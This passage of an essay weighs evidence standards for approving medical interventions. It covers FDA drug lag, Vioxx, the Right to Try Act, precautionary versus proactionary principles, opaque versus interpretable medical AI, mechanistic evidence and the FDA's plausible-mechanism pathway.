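The evidence that the FDA failed to filter out bad drugs is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The share of doubtful drugs halved, and with only 174 drugs in the comparison, a result that narrowly misses statistical significance can't show that the agency made no difference. Gieringer reports two further criticisms. The first is that the slowdown began some months before the amendments took effect and also occurred in other countries, so part of it may have had other causes, such as greater caution among companies after thalidomide. The British comparison partly answers this, because introductions of new drugs fell much further in the United States than in Britain. The second is that Peltzman measured the value of drugs by what people paid for them, although worthless patent medicines have often sold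 very well.

Peltzman's article leaves drug safety aside, but later critics of the law address it. Charles Hooper and David Henderson, in an essay excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, call the amendments a second and worse disaster. They argue that the law led to deaths because companies developed and sold fewer good drugs, and that it would have done little or nothing to prevent the first disaster. The FDA had indeed kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. But as Peltzman notes, some American doctors had received the drug for experiments, which the government barely regulated, and the amendments gave the FDA control over such testing.

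Other researchers compared approval dates across countries to measure the "drug lag", the extra time Americans waited for drugs already in use abroad. William Wardell and Louis Lasagna (1974) found that British doctors had more potentially valuable new drugs to choose from than American doctors. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1980 that four of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the United States. These comparisons don't establish that the wait was a mistake, because a country that approves a drug later can learn from injuries elsewhere, which is how the United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide.

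Gieringer estimated, from death statistics and conversations with medical experts, that drugs lowered annual American mortality by 33 to 68 deaths per 100,000 people between 1960 and 1977. That is a fall of about 2 to 4 deaths per 100,000 each year. If every drug had arrived a year late, each year's death rate would have been higher by that amount. In a population of 220 million, this means roughly 4,300 to 8,800 extra deaths a year, or 43,000 to 88,000 in a decade.

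To estimate the harm that regulation prevents, he used reports of people injured by new drugs in countries with looser rules. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' remarks about the FDA, reproduces his estimate that American regulation prevented some 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. On these figures, delay seems to do far more harm than regulation prevents. But he calls the mortality figures "best guess" estimates, a uniform one-year lag is a simplification, and injury reports miss most of the harm from drugs.

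Vioxx, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, shows how much harm estimates of the benefits of faster drug approval can miss. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for quicker decisions, and the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that these faster reviews produced a net gain of $14–31 billion. Their calculation included 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a figure based on reports to the FDA. David Graham and colleagues (2005) compared Vioxx users in a Californian health plan with people on similar painkillers, and estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationally. If 44% were fatal, Vioxx killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people, and the cost of those deaths is enough to turn the estimated gain from faster approval into a loss. An FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a model built on assumptions, and the FDA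 might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review.

The heart attacks caused by Vioxx also complicate the argument from unseen victims, because deaths from a bad approval can go unnoticed just as deaths from delay do. Thalidomide caused unusual deformities that doctors noticed, but heart attacks are common, so most families of Vioxx's victims had no reason to suspect a painkiller.

Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, identifies a harm from delay that most estimates leave out. People who can't get an approved treatment may turn to substitutes that the FDA doesn't control and nobody has shown to be safe or effective. He also finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits for health and the wider economy. This is strong evidence for quick decisions, but it doesn't show that critics should carry the burden of proof, because the vaccine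 makers still had to run trials with tens of thousands of volunteers before the FDA let them distribute their products.

### Informed choice and the right to try

Gieringer would let patients decide whether to take an untested drug. The FDA would make sure they knew the risks, but would no longer keep the drug from them. He argues that "safe" has no single meaning, because people differ in their bodies and in how much risk they will accept. A patient with months to live may reasonably take a drug that a healthier person would refuse. However, the proposal depends on useful warnings, and the dangers of an unexplained drug may be unknown.

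The American Right to Try Act of 2018 put a limited version of this idea into law. It lets people with life-threatening illnesses take an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission if they have exhausted the approved treatments, can't join a trial of the drug, and give written consent. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial, the first small test in people, and its maker must still be developing it. The maker may refuse to supply it.

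Few patients seem to have used the law. Companies must report each year on the drugs they supply under it, and the FDA's summaries for the first years list only a handful of drugs. Patients could already seek experimental drugs through expanded access, which requires the FDA's permission, but the agency was granting about 99% of requests before the new law passed. Regulators were therefore not the main obstacle for patients who applied. A company may turn patients away because it has too little of the drug or fears the cost. The Act also restricts how the FDA can use these patients' results when reviewing the drug, which reassures companies, but regulators learn less from each case.

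### Permissionless innovation and the proactionary principle

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer extends the permissive default to technology in general. He argues that experiments with new technologies and business models should be "permitted by default" unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm to society. He thinks people can deal with other problems as they arise, through lawsuits, insurance, education and existing consumer law, and that policies built around worst cases prevent the best outcomes. He accepts precaution against some harms, such as those that are highly probable, immediate and irreversible.

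The philosopher Max More wrote his proactionary principle in 2004 as a rival to the precautionary principle. He considers the freedom to innovate valuable to humanity and puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. He says officials should judge risks by the available science rather than public perception, treat natural and technological risks alike, and count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. He argues mainly that people learn by experimenting, so a rule that requires full knowledge before anyone experiments prevents them from gaining it. When there are several threats to address, he gives priority to irreversible effects over temporary ones.

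Both authors leave room for restrictions, but their standard of proof could be too high for unexplained interventions. For example, the earlier treatment with a benefit of 1 and a possible harm of 99 is worth approving only if the chance of harm is below 1%. A critic who proved that the chance was 2% would have shown that people should not use the treatment, but not that harm was highly probable. More's point about learning also supports controlled trials, because researchers usually learn more from them than from open sale by having a comparison group.

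### Tomasik's symmetric approach

Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, rejects a strong presumption in either direction. He imagines two new pesticides, each tested in one preliminary study. The first appears very likely to cause cancer, and the second shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise has to treat them alike. Tomasik would instead assign each a rough probability of causing cancer, say 0.9 and 0.4, and compare expected values. He admits that such numbers are somewhat arbitrary, but thinks it even more arbitrary to set both to 1. Assuming that both are harmless would also ignore the difference in evidence.

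He nevertheless recommends great caution with powerful, unprecedented technologies. His example is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way to build machines from individual molecules. If it works, people could enjoy it for billions of years, so they would lose little by delaying it briefly. If it goes wrong, the damage could be permanent.

A simple model shows why the expected values favour delay. Suppose a technology would yield the same benefit every year for T years, and a disaster at the outset would destroy all of it. Waiting one year loses one year's benefit. If the extra research lowers the chance of disaster by d, it saves d × T years' benefit on average, so waiting is worthwhile when d is greater than 1/T. The research would have to lower the chance by more than 5 percentage points for a drug that a better one will replace in 20 years, but only by more than 0.1 points for a technology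 that could last 1,000 years.

The model assumes that the year of waiting is spent usefully and that nobody else goes ahead in the meantime. Tomasik worries about the second assumption because less scrupulous developers could overtake careful ones, and he favours coordinated controls similar to arms control. The model also assumes that benefits to future people can fully replace benefits to people alive now, although a patient who will die this year gains nothing from those later benefits.

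### Conditions for a permissive default

Allowing an intervention until someone shows harm means that its users discover the failures. That can be acceptable if the harms appear soon. Suppose 10,000 people a month start using a product that injures 1% of them. If the injuries appear at once and the regulator stops sales after a month, the product has injured 100 people. If the injuries take ten years to appear, about 12,000 users will be on course for injury by the time the first case appears.

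Someone must also be able to trace the harm to its source, which was easier with thalidomide than with Vioxx. This is harder when the mechanism is unknown, because investigators don't know which injuries to look for. Victims also can't sue for compensation if they don't know what hurt them, and even a successful claim does little if the company is bankrupt or the victim has died.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the harm. Patients can stop taking a pill, but surgeons can't always safely remove a faulty implant, and CFCs already in the atmosphere went on damaging the ozone layer after governments restricted their production.

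An intervention can meet these conditions for one kind of harm but not for another. Lithium largely meets them for acute poisoning, from which many patients recover once they stop taking the drug, but not for kidney decline, which is slow, has many other possible causes, and may not reverse when treatment ends.

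## The view that tested results are enough

Some people accept that the proponent must supply the evidence but see no reason to require a mechanism. If good trials show that an intervention does more good than the alternatives, they would let people use it even if no one can explain how it works. American drug law already works this way.

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019, in a dispute about medical software. Some of the most accurate diagnostic programs use calculations that nobody can follow, and critics wanted doctors to prefer simpler programs even if those were somewhat less accurate.

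### The engineer and the physician

London begins with structural engineering, a profession in which it is reasonable to demand explanations. A structural engineer knows which features of the site, materials and design determine whether a bridge will stand. She can quantify them and predict, within a useful margin of error, how the bridge will behave under load before anyone builds it. She can also tell a client why a pier can't be thinner. Such explanations help outsiders catch avoidable mistakes and see that she isn't just imposing her own tastes.

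Aristotle used the word *techne* for practical skill that includes an account of why its methods work, and he contrasted it with skill that comes only from experience. He thought that someone who knows chicken is good for patients, but not why, would do more good than someone who knows lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean, because the first person can at least choose the right food. A proper physician has both kinds of knowledge. Aristotle also warned against demanding the reason in every subject, since in some it is enough to establish the fact.

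London first argues that doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They do not fully understand many diseases, and they used aspirin and lithium for decades without knowing how either worked. Their own judgement can be just as hard to explain. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, a doctor adjusts the treatment using associations that she may be unable to spell out, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. An unexplained program is therefore less unusual in medicine than its critics suggest.

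His second step is to argue that a trial can be more reliable than the theory that inspired it. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups should be alike in everything except the treatment. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the treatment is very probably the cause. That conclusion holds even if the theory behind the treatment is wrong.

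London argues that a general demand for explanation can therefore lead to deaths. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 people with a certain cancer each year. An opaque program detects 95% of the cases and a transparent one detects 90%, with the same number of false alarms. A hospital that insists on the transparent program misses 100 cancers a year instead of 50. It owes the additional 50 patients an account of how they benefited from that choice.

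Doctors may also overrate their own judgement, which is the alternative to software. London, in *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), cites decades of work by psychologists such as Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, who argued that simple algorithms often outperform clinicians at specific diagnostic and predictive tasks. This work is good evidence for testing experts instead of deferring to them, but weaker evidence for opaque software, because the algorithms Meehl studied were simple enough for anyone to read.

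### Four convincing theories

For much of the twentieth century, the standard treatment for breast cancer was radical mastectomy, which removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. The American surgeon William Halsted had taught that the cancer spreads outward, reaching the nearby nodes before the rest of the body, so a surgeon who cut widely enough could remove it all. The operation improved control of the cancer around the breast. Some surgeons also took out the nodes near the breastbone, but according to *Evolving Trends in Surgical Management of Breast Cancer*, this did not help patients live longer.

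In 1971 the surgeon Bernard Fisher and his colleagues began a randomised trial of less extensive operations. They divided 1,079 women whose lymph nodes seemed free of cancer among three treatments: radical mastectomy, removal of the breast followed by radiation, and removal of the breast alone, with the nodes taken out later only if cancer appeared there. Another 586 women, whose nodes seemed to contain cancer, had one of the first two treatments.

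*Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial comparing radical mastectomy, total mastectomy* (2002) reports no significant difference in survival between treatments, whether or not the women's lymph nodes appeared free of cancer. Among women whose nodes appeared clear, those who had only the breast removed died at 1.03 times the rate of those who had the radical operation. The 95% confidence interval was 0.87 to 1.23, so the data are consistent with a death rate anywhere from 13% lower to 23% higher. The trial can't rule out a difference of a few percentage points in survival, but it gave no support to the radical operation, which is much more damaging.

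One finding counts directly against Halsted's theory. About 40% of the women in the radical group had cancer in nodes that had seemed clear. Because the trial assigned treatments at random, roughly the same share of the other women must have had it too, yet they survived about as well with those nodes left in place. *Progress in Local Treatment of Breast Cancer* describes Fisher as driven by a rival theory, that breast cancer is a disease of the whole body. That theory gave him a reason to run the trial, but the results were needed to show that surgeons could do less.

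A theory about doses misled cancer doctors in the 1980s. They had laboratory and clinical evidence that larger doses of certain drugs shrank more tumours. Such doses also destroy bone marrow, so doctors collected blood-forming cells from the patient beforehand and returned them afterwards. Several non-randomised studies suggested that women with breast cancer lived longer after this treatment, and its use in North America rose sixfold between 1989 and 1995.

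Those early studies could have been seriously biased by how doctors chose patients. Suppose that half of all patients are fit enough for a transplant and would live three years whatever treatment they received, while the rest would live one. If doctors give transplants only to the fit patients, transplant patients will live an average of three years, compared with two for all patients. The transplant will appear to add a year of life even though it does nothing.

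Randomised trials could have settled the matter early, but they were hard to fill, partly because women saw the transplant as their chance of a cure. Testing Treatments' *Bone marrow transplantation* describes two studies that took seven years to fill instead of the expected three or so. CancerNetwork estimates that about 30,000 women had the treatment in the meantime.

Berry, Ueno and colleagues (2011), in *High-Dose Chemotherapy With Autologous Hematopoietic Stem-Cell Transplantation in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, pooled the records of 866 women from six randomised trials, all with breast cancer that had spread. Median survival was 2.16 years with high doses and 2.02 years without, a gap of about seven weeks that could easily be chance (P = 0.08). As the theory predicted, high doses delayed the growth of the cancer, from a median of 0.69 years to 0.91, a difference too large to put down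 to chance. But it was a mistake to assume that a better tumour response would give patients much more life, although Berry and colleagues leave room for a small effect on survival.

The third theory was that beta carotene and vitamin A might prevent lung cancer. Researchers tested it in the Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial (CARET), which gave 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers either both substances every day or a placebo. The trial's main paper, *Effects of a combination of beta carotene and vitamin A*, reports 388 new lung cancers over an average of four years. People taking the supplements had 1.28 times the placebo group's risk of lung cancer and 1.17 times its risk of death from any cause. The researchers stopped the trial 21 months early.

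Cardiologists expected that suppressing irregular beats after a heart attack would prevent sudden deaths, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) randomised only patients whose irregular beats one of the drugs could suppress. If the theory was right, these patients were the most likely to benefit. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. These are death rates of 8.3% and 3.5%, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

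The investigators withdrew both drugs without knowing why the drugs killed people, and in their final report they described the mechanism of the extra deaths as unknown. Outcome evidence was enough to establish the harm, and it can also be enough to establish a benefit.

In three of these cases, doctors had already achieved better control around the breast, a smaller tumour or a steadier heartbeat, and a plausible theory persuaded them that this result would lead to longer life. The view that tested results are enough therefore requires tests that measure what patients care about and compare the treatment fairly with the alternative.

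The four cases show that a convincing mechanism is not sufficient, but they don't show that it is unnecessary, because a regulator who required both a mechanism and a successful trial would also have turned down all four treatments. To show that a mechanism is unnecessary, London has to rely on treatments such as lithium.

Four failures also cannot show how often medical theories mislead. The record of drug development is better evidence. London cites figures from 2006 to 2015 showing that about nine in ten drugs that entered development never won approval, and that half of those that reached the last and largest stage of trials failed there. Most of these drugs had some theory behind them. The failure rate overstates how often the theories were wrong, because companies also abandon drugs for commercial reasons and a correct theory can still produce a bad drug. Even allowing for this, there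 is little reason to accept a theory in place of a trial.

### Explanations added afterwards

Some developers try to satisfy both sides by keeping the opaque program and adding a second one to explain its answers. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that this does little to benefit patients and may leave them worse off.

They distinguish two kinds of software that people often confuse. An interpretable program makes its predictions with a formula or a set of rules that a person can read with reasonable effort. An "explainable" program makes its predictions with an unreadable model, and a second algorithm then looks for a simple formula that gives similar answers. The second algorithm learns from the unreadable model's predictions, not from the patients' original data. Its formula may list the features of a scan that seem to have mattered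 most, but the unreadable model still makes the diagnosis.

The simple formula can't match the program perfectly, or the program would be unnecessary. If the two agree on 95 scans out of 100, the formula gives the wrong account of the other five, which may be the scans on which a doctor most needs help. Babic and colleagues call the doctor's false impression of knowing how the software works "ersatz understanding".

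The explanations can also be unstable. Changing a few pixels may produce a quite different explanation, and even an expert could not say why. An investigator who relies on the explanation after a mistake is examining an approximation of what went wrong. A neat explanation can also make doctors overconfident, since people readily fit it into a story they already believe.

Requiring these explanations could also lower accuracy. If regulators allow only software that a simple formula can imitate, developers will have to avoid some of the complex models that do best on images and genetic data. Simpler models often do about as well on a modest number of well-organised patient records, so using an interpretable program there may sacrifice little or no accuracy.

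Babic and colleagues want regulators to examine how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some of the riskier devices. This would have been a real change, because when they wrote, the FDA had cleared most such devices as substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Some patients were therefore relying on software that had been neither explained nor tested in a trial, and London's view does not support that either.

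Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness. If software ranks patients for a limited number of dialysis machines, the people who lose out have a claim to know the rules in advance, and Babic and colleagues would accept a less accurate program to make that possible. Their argument also applies to only one technique, so it is not a reason to reject an explanation that faithfully describes the calculations a program performs.

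### Where the conditions fail

London would limit each program to specific tasks on which researchers have checked its accuracy, much as a drug's label lists the conditions it treats. He thinks developers should test it on data from varied settings and look for where it stops being reliable. A trial should then compare it with the usual care, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards. In his 2018 essay, London adds that the testing should be independent.

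Software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina can meet these conditions. Specialists have already graded many such photographs, so researchers can check the program's answers against theirs. Doctors can compare it with an ordinary eye examination, and a clinic can restrict its use to the kinds of patients and cameras included in the tests. The conditions are harder to meet for an operation that no one has yet performed on a person, or for a general-purpose AI system, which people can use for almost any task they can put into words.

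| Condition | Eye-disease software | First-in-human operation | General-purpose AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Met | Met | Not met |
| Known answers or results to check against | Met | Not met | Met for some tasks |
| Comparison with an existing alternative | Met | Not yet possible | Possible for some tasks |
| Use only on cases like those tested | Can be met | Not met | Not met |

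The surgeon has a clear purpose and probably knows how patients fare under the existing treatment, but she has no human results for the new operation. She can practise on animals, but London warns that animal studies predict human results poorly. She therefore can't use his view to decide whether to operate on the first patient, because the evidence it depends on doesn't exist. She has to rely on anatomy, experience with similar operations and what will happen to the patient without the operation.

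This problem shrinks as more patients have the operation. After fifty operations, surgeons have results to examine, and a randomised comparison may be possible. The early results can still be misleading, because surgeons improve with practice and may pick patients who are likely to do well, which is why marrow transplants looked so promising. But the operation stays much the same, so each new patient adds to what surgeons know about it.

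A general-purpose AI system is hard to test because people use it for so many different tasks. A developer can score the system on mathematics problems with known answers and compare it with human experts, but a high score is evidence only about mathematics. The same system may also advise someone on a divorce, where there is no answer key. Users will make requests that no tester thought of, and some will search for requests that make it misbehave. Further testing helps, but new uses keep appearing, and a new version may behave differently from the one that developers tested. Even a large set of tests can miss rare failures.

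London's rule could still apply to such a system one task at a time. A hospital might test it on summarising patients' records, compare its summaries with those of doctors, and permit only that use. Good results would justify that use, but not offering the system to the public for every purpose, and London says that regulators should discourage likely uses that no one has validated. Followed strictly, his view would restrict a general-purpose system much more than eye-disease software, even if both are equally opaque.

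The structural engineer has less of this difficulty. She can vouch for a bridge that nobody has built because she knows which causes will act on it and how. A trial supports predictions only about cases similar to those it tested, and judging whether a new case is similar enough requires at least a rough idea of what makes the intervention work or fail.

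## The view that an explanation is part of the proof

Some philosophers of medicine think that a successful trial leaves the proof incomplete. In 2007 Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. Under this view, now called the Russo–Williamson thesis, the promoter of a treatment needs some evidence of a mechanism as well as outcome evidence.

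Requiring both a correlation and a mechanism prevents mistakes that either requirement alone would allow. A correlation can come from chance or from the way doctors choose patients, as it did with marrow transplants for breast cancer. A real mechanism can have no overall effect because something else cancels it out. Exercise burns energy but also makes people hungry, so knowing how muscles use energy doesn't settle whether exercise makes people thinner.

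The thesis requires only evidence that a mechanism exists, which is much easier to supply than a full account of the mechanism. Williamson has since accepted that several good trials can provide this evidence by themselves, because once chance and bias are unlikely, a real causal link is the best remaining explanation. On that reading, lithium could meet the requirement.

The requirement has more effect when a result conflicts with what people already know about causes. In 2001 the physician Leonard Leibovici published a randomised trial of prayer for 3,393 patients with bloodstream infections. Patients in the prayer group had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, but the prayers were said four to ten years after the patients had been in hospital. Leibovici wanted to know whether readers would believe a properly conducted trial of something impossible.

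Probability theory explains why they shouldn't. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of a positive result if a treatment works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. If doctors thought beforehand that the treatment had an even chance of working, a positive result should raise their estimate to:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94%

If they gave it one chance in a hundred, the same result should raise their estimate only to about 14%. The starting estimate comes partly from knowledge of mechanisms. But a treatment with no known mechanism should start with a much higher estimate than one that contradicts everything known about causes. Nobody in 1949 could explain how lithium might calm a manic patient, but nothing in chemistry or biology ruled it out.

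### Howick's objections

The philosopher Jeremy Howick objected in 2011 that doctors often accept treatments without knowing how they work, and are right to do so. Surgeons adopted general anaesthesia in the 1840s because it prevented pain during operations, and researchers are still working out how anaesthetics cause unconsciousness.

Howick also argued that reasoning from mechanisms has a bad record. In the 1950s the American paediatrician Benjamin Spock began advising parents to lay babies on their fronts, reasoning that a baby on its back might choke on vomit. But sleeping on the front raises the risk of cot death. Ruth Gilbert and colleagues (2005) estimated that if doctors had reviewed the available evidence in 1970, they might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in Britain alone.

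Spock's advice and the heart drugs that killed patients in CAST would both have failed the Russo–Williamson test, because each had a mechanism behind it but no good outcome evidence. Brendan Clarke and colleagues, including Russo and Williamson, argued in 2014 against the official schemes for grading medical evidence, which normally rank statistical trials above evidence of mechanisms. They regard the two as complementary and want reviewers to assess both explicitly.

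Ignaz Semmelweis's work is a harder case for defenders of the thesis. In 1847 he had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and the share of mothers who died fell from 11.4% in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Many doctors rejected his explanation, that their hands carried particles from corpses, and accepted handwashing only after germ theory supplied a better one. Defenders can cite this as evidence that medicine requires a mechanism in practice, but women died while doctors waited for one, so it is poor evidence that medicine should require one.

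A strict version of the view that an explanation is part of the proof would have kept handwashing out of hospitals, and a lenient version adds little to a set of good trials. The view is therefore more convincing as advice on weighing evidence than as a condition of approval.

### Carrying a result to other people

Mechanisms are more clearly needed when someone wants to use a result outside the trial that produced it. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright distinguishes knowing that something worked somewhere from knowing that it will work here. One of her examples is a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that taught mothers about nutrition and gave extra food to children. Malnutrition fell, but a similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little. One explanation, which no one could have inferred from the Indian results alone, is that in many Bangladeshi households men did the shopping and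 mothers-in-law decided who ate what, so teaching mothers had less effect.

Codeine is a medical example. The body converts it to morphine using an enzyme, and people with extra copies of the enzyme's gene produce morphine unusually fast. Some children with this trait died after taking ordinary doses following tonsil surgery. About 1–2% of northern Europeans have the trait, compared with 29% in a study of Ethiopians. Someone who knew the results of a northern European trial but not the mechanism would have no reason to expect a different risk in Ethiopia.

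In a 2008 book, Steel described a difficulty with extrapolating from animals to people. To apply a result from rats to people, a researcher has to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if she already knew that much about people, she wouldn't need the rats. His solution is to learn the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the steps where the species are likely to differ. For example, aflatoxin, a poison from mould, causes liver cancer in rats but rarely in mice. Human livers process it more as rat livers do, so rats are a better guide to human risk than mice.

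Howick and colleagues replied in 2013 that researchers seldom know mechanisms well enough to extrapolate from them, and that mechanisms can behave unexpectedly outside the laboratory. Another trial in the new population would be more reliable, but nobody can run one for every age, dose and combination of illnesses, so doctors have to extrapolate. Without a mechanism, they have only a general impression of how similar their patients are to those in the original trial.

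This suggests a compromise with London, who would limit diagnostic programs to uses that researchers have tested. A promoter with good trials but no known mechanism could win approval for patients like those in the trials. Approval for wider use would require more trials or a well-supported explanation of why the results should apply to other patients.

### The pneumonia model

Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe a medical program that seemed accurate but could have killed patients. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the patients at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate program was a neural network, whose calculations nobody could follow. Another program, which produced readable rules, learned from the same records that asthma lowered a patient's risk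 of death.

Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals knew this and usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they died at a lower rate than other patients. The correlation between asthma and survival in the records was real, but it depended on care that the program might cause hospitals to withdraw.

Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home, while 10% of other patients die. A program trained on hospital records estimates asthmatic patients' risk of death at 5% and recommends sending them home. If doctors followed that advice, four times as many asthmatic patients would die. Testing the program on more records from the same hospitals would not expose the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in those records also received intensive care.

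The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients. They could have corrected its treatment of asthma, but they knew about that problem only because a different program had produced a readable rule. The network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues presented a readable model, trained on the records of about 14,000 patients, that let doctors see and change the effect of each factor. It predicted deaths about as well as the opaque methods they compared it with. It also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with a history of heart disease or chest pain, perhaps because they, like the asthma patients, had received faster care.

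London denies that the asthma rule was a mistake. The program correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who needed more help than they were getting. It could not predict what would happen if care changed, and the remedy is to use a program only for decisions researchers have tested it on. London adds that a readable program may increase the danger, because people can mistake its correlations for causes. Correcting the figure for asthma also leaves every other figure dependent on the care patients received.

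He is right about the problem, but the trial he proposes could miss the harm. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and a trial compares the program's advice with ordinary practice. On the figures above, sending the asthmatic patients home causes 7.5 extra deaths. If better decisions lower the death rate among the other 950 by one percentage point, they prevent 9.5 deaths. The trial would show two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients under the program, so the program would look better than ordinary practice. A doctor who could read the asthma rule could prevent the extra deaths before any patient was at risk, while keeping most of the benefit.

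To do this, the doctor would have to both see what pattern the program had learned and know enough about asthma to realise that the pattern was dangerous to follow. A readable program is much less useful when the people reading it know little about the causes involved.

### Accuracy and what doctors do with it

London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that a blanket preference for accuracy may be one too. They accept that doctors already use treatments they can't explain, and that this is a powerful argument against banning opaque programs. But doctors may still have reason to prefer programs they can understand.

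A diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Hatherley and colleagues cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. People are more likely to do this if they are experts, have seen the program make a mistake, or find it opaque.

Suppose, as before, that an opaque program detects 95% of 1,000 cancers and a transparent one detects 90%. If doctors act on 85% of the opaque program's correct findings and 95% of the transparent program's, the transparent program helps more patients (about 855, compared with 808) despite being less accurate.

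These percentages are invented, and only a trial could supply real ones. London also wants trials that measure results for patients, and those results would reflect any tendency of doctors to ignore the program. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Opaque programs have also done better in practice since Hatherley and colleagues wrote. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists using AI found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard screening. More detections may not mean fewer deaths, but distrust did not stop the radiologists from using the program.

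Hatherley and colleagues also discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that readable models have to be less accurate. She would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no readable model performs as well. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the opaque model. No one could literally meet this standard, since a better readable model might always turn up later. A regulator could instead require a developer to seriously try to build a readable model and publish the comparison.

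### How well mechanisms predict success

A plausible theory is weak evidence that a drug will work, but genetic evidence is stronger. Some people are born with variants that make a protein called PCSK9 less active, and they have low cholesterol and fewer heart attacks. This gave companies good reason to expect that a drug blocking PCSK9 would help, and such drugs do prevent heart attacks.

Eric Minikel and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 30,000 pairings of a drug's target with a disease and checked whether variants in the target's gene were linked to that disease or a similar one. Programmes with this genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from the first human trials to the market as those without it. The figure was 3.7 times when the evidence came from inherited disorders in which the responsible gene is usually well established.

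If 10% of programmes without genetic support succeed, a 2.6-fold advantage means 26% of programmes with genetic support succeed, and roughly three in four still fail. A genetic variant is also partly outcome evidence, because it is a natural experiment on people who have lived with the altered protein since birth. The study therefore supports mechanisms tested in people more than it supports theories from the laboratory.

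The drug TGN1412 shows how badly a laboratory theory can fail on safety. The German company TeGenero designed this antibody to activate T cells, a type of immune cell, through the CD28 receptor. It expected the drug to favour the T cells that restrain the immune system, which might have made it useful against diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. Monkeys have a CD28 receptor that closely resembles the human one, and they tolerated high doses.

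In March 2006, six healthy men in London received an experimental drug at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. Within about 90 minutes, their bodies began releasing massive amounts of inflammatory proteins, and all six went into intensive care with organ failure. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

Later research found a likely explanation. Some human T cells that release these proteins carry CD28, but the corresponding cells in the monkeys don't. A safety factor of 500 can allow for people being more sensitive than monkeys, but not for a response the monkeys couldn't have. TeGenero had compared the receptor across species but not the cells that carry it, so it missed the difference.

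The British government's expert group responded by asking for more attention to mechanisms. It recommended that researchers use tests on human cells to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect, and start there when a drug is risky. It also recommended treating volunteers one at a time at first. Choosing a low starting dose is a safer use of mechanisms, because an incomplete theory can give researchers good reason to lower a dose but much weaker grounds for assuming that a dose is safe.

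### The FDA's plausible mechanism framework

The FDA has proposed rules for treatments that are the opposite of lithium, with a well-understood mechanism but hardly any trial data. Some genetic diseases are so rare that a treatment for a particular mutation may have only one patient. Prasad and Makary (2025) set out the idea in *FDA's New Plausible Mechanism Pathway*, when Prasad ran the agency's biologics centre and Makary ran the agency. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), followed in February.

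Their model case was KJ, an American baby with CPS1 deficiency. His liver could not properly process the ammonia that the body makes from protein, and ammonia damages the brain. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated him with a gene editor made for his mutation. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) lists five conditions in the draft, and KJ's case roughly matches them.

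| Condition | KJ's case |
|---|---|
| A specific abnormality that causes the disease | A mutation called Q335X |
| A therapy aimed at that abnormality or a closely related step | An editor designed to correct the mutation |
| A well-documented course of the disease without treatment | About half of babies with the severe form die in early infancy |
| Confirmation that the therapy reached or edited its target | The editor changed 42% of liver cells in mice |
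| Improvement in the patient's condition | KJ could eat more protein and take less medicine |

The figure for mice comes from Fierce Biotech's *FDA illuminates new approval pathway for bespoke gene editing therapies*. KJ's doctors considered a liver biopsy too dangerous, so they did not directly measure the editing in his liver.

The draft keeps the legal standard, so companies must still supply substantial evidence that the treatment works, in this case one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. According to another law firm, Ropes & Gray, the FDA expects the first study in humans to be the main evidence. The agency may accept a comparison of patients before and after treatment if it knows what would have happened to them untreated.

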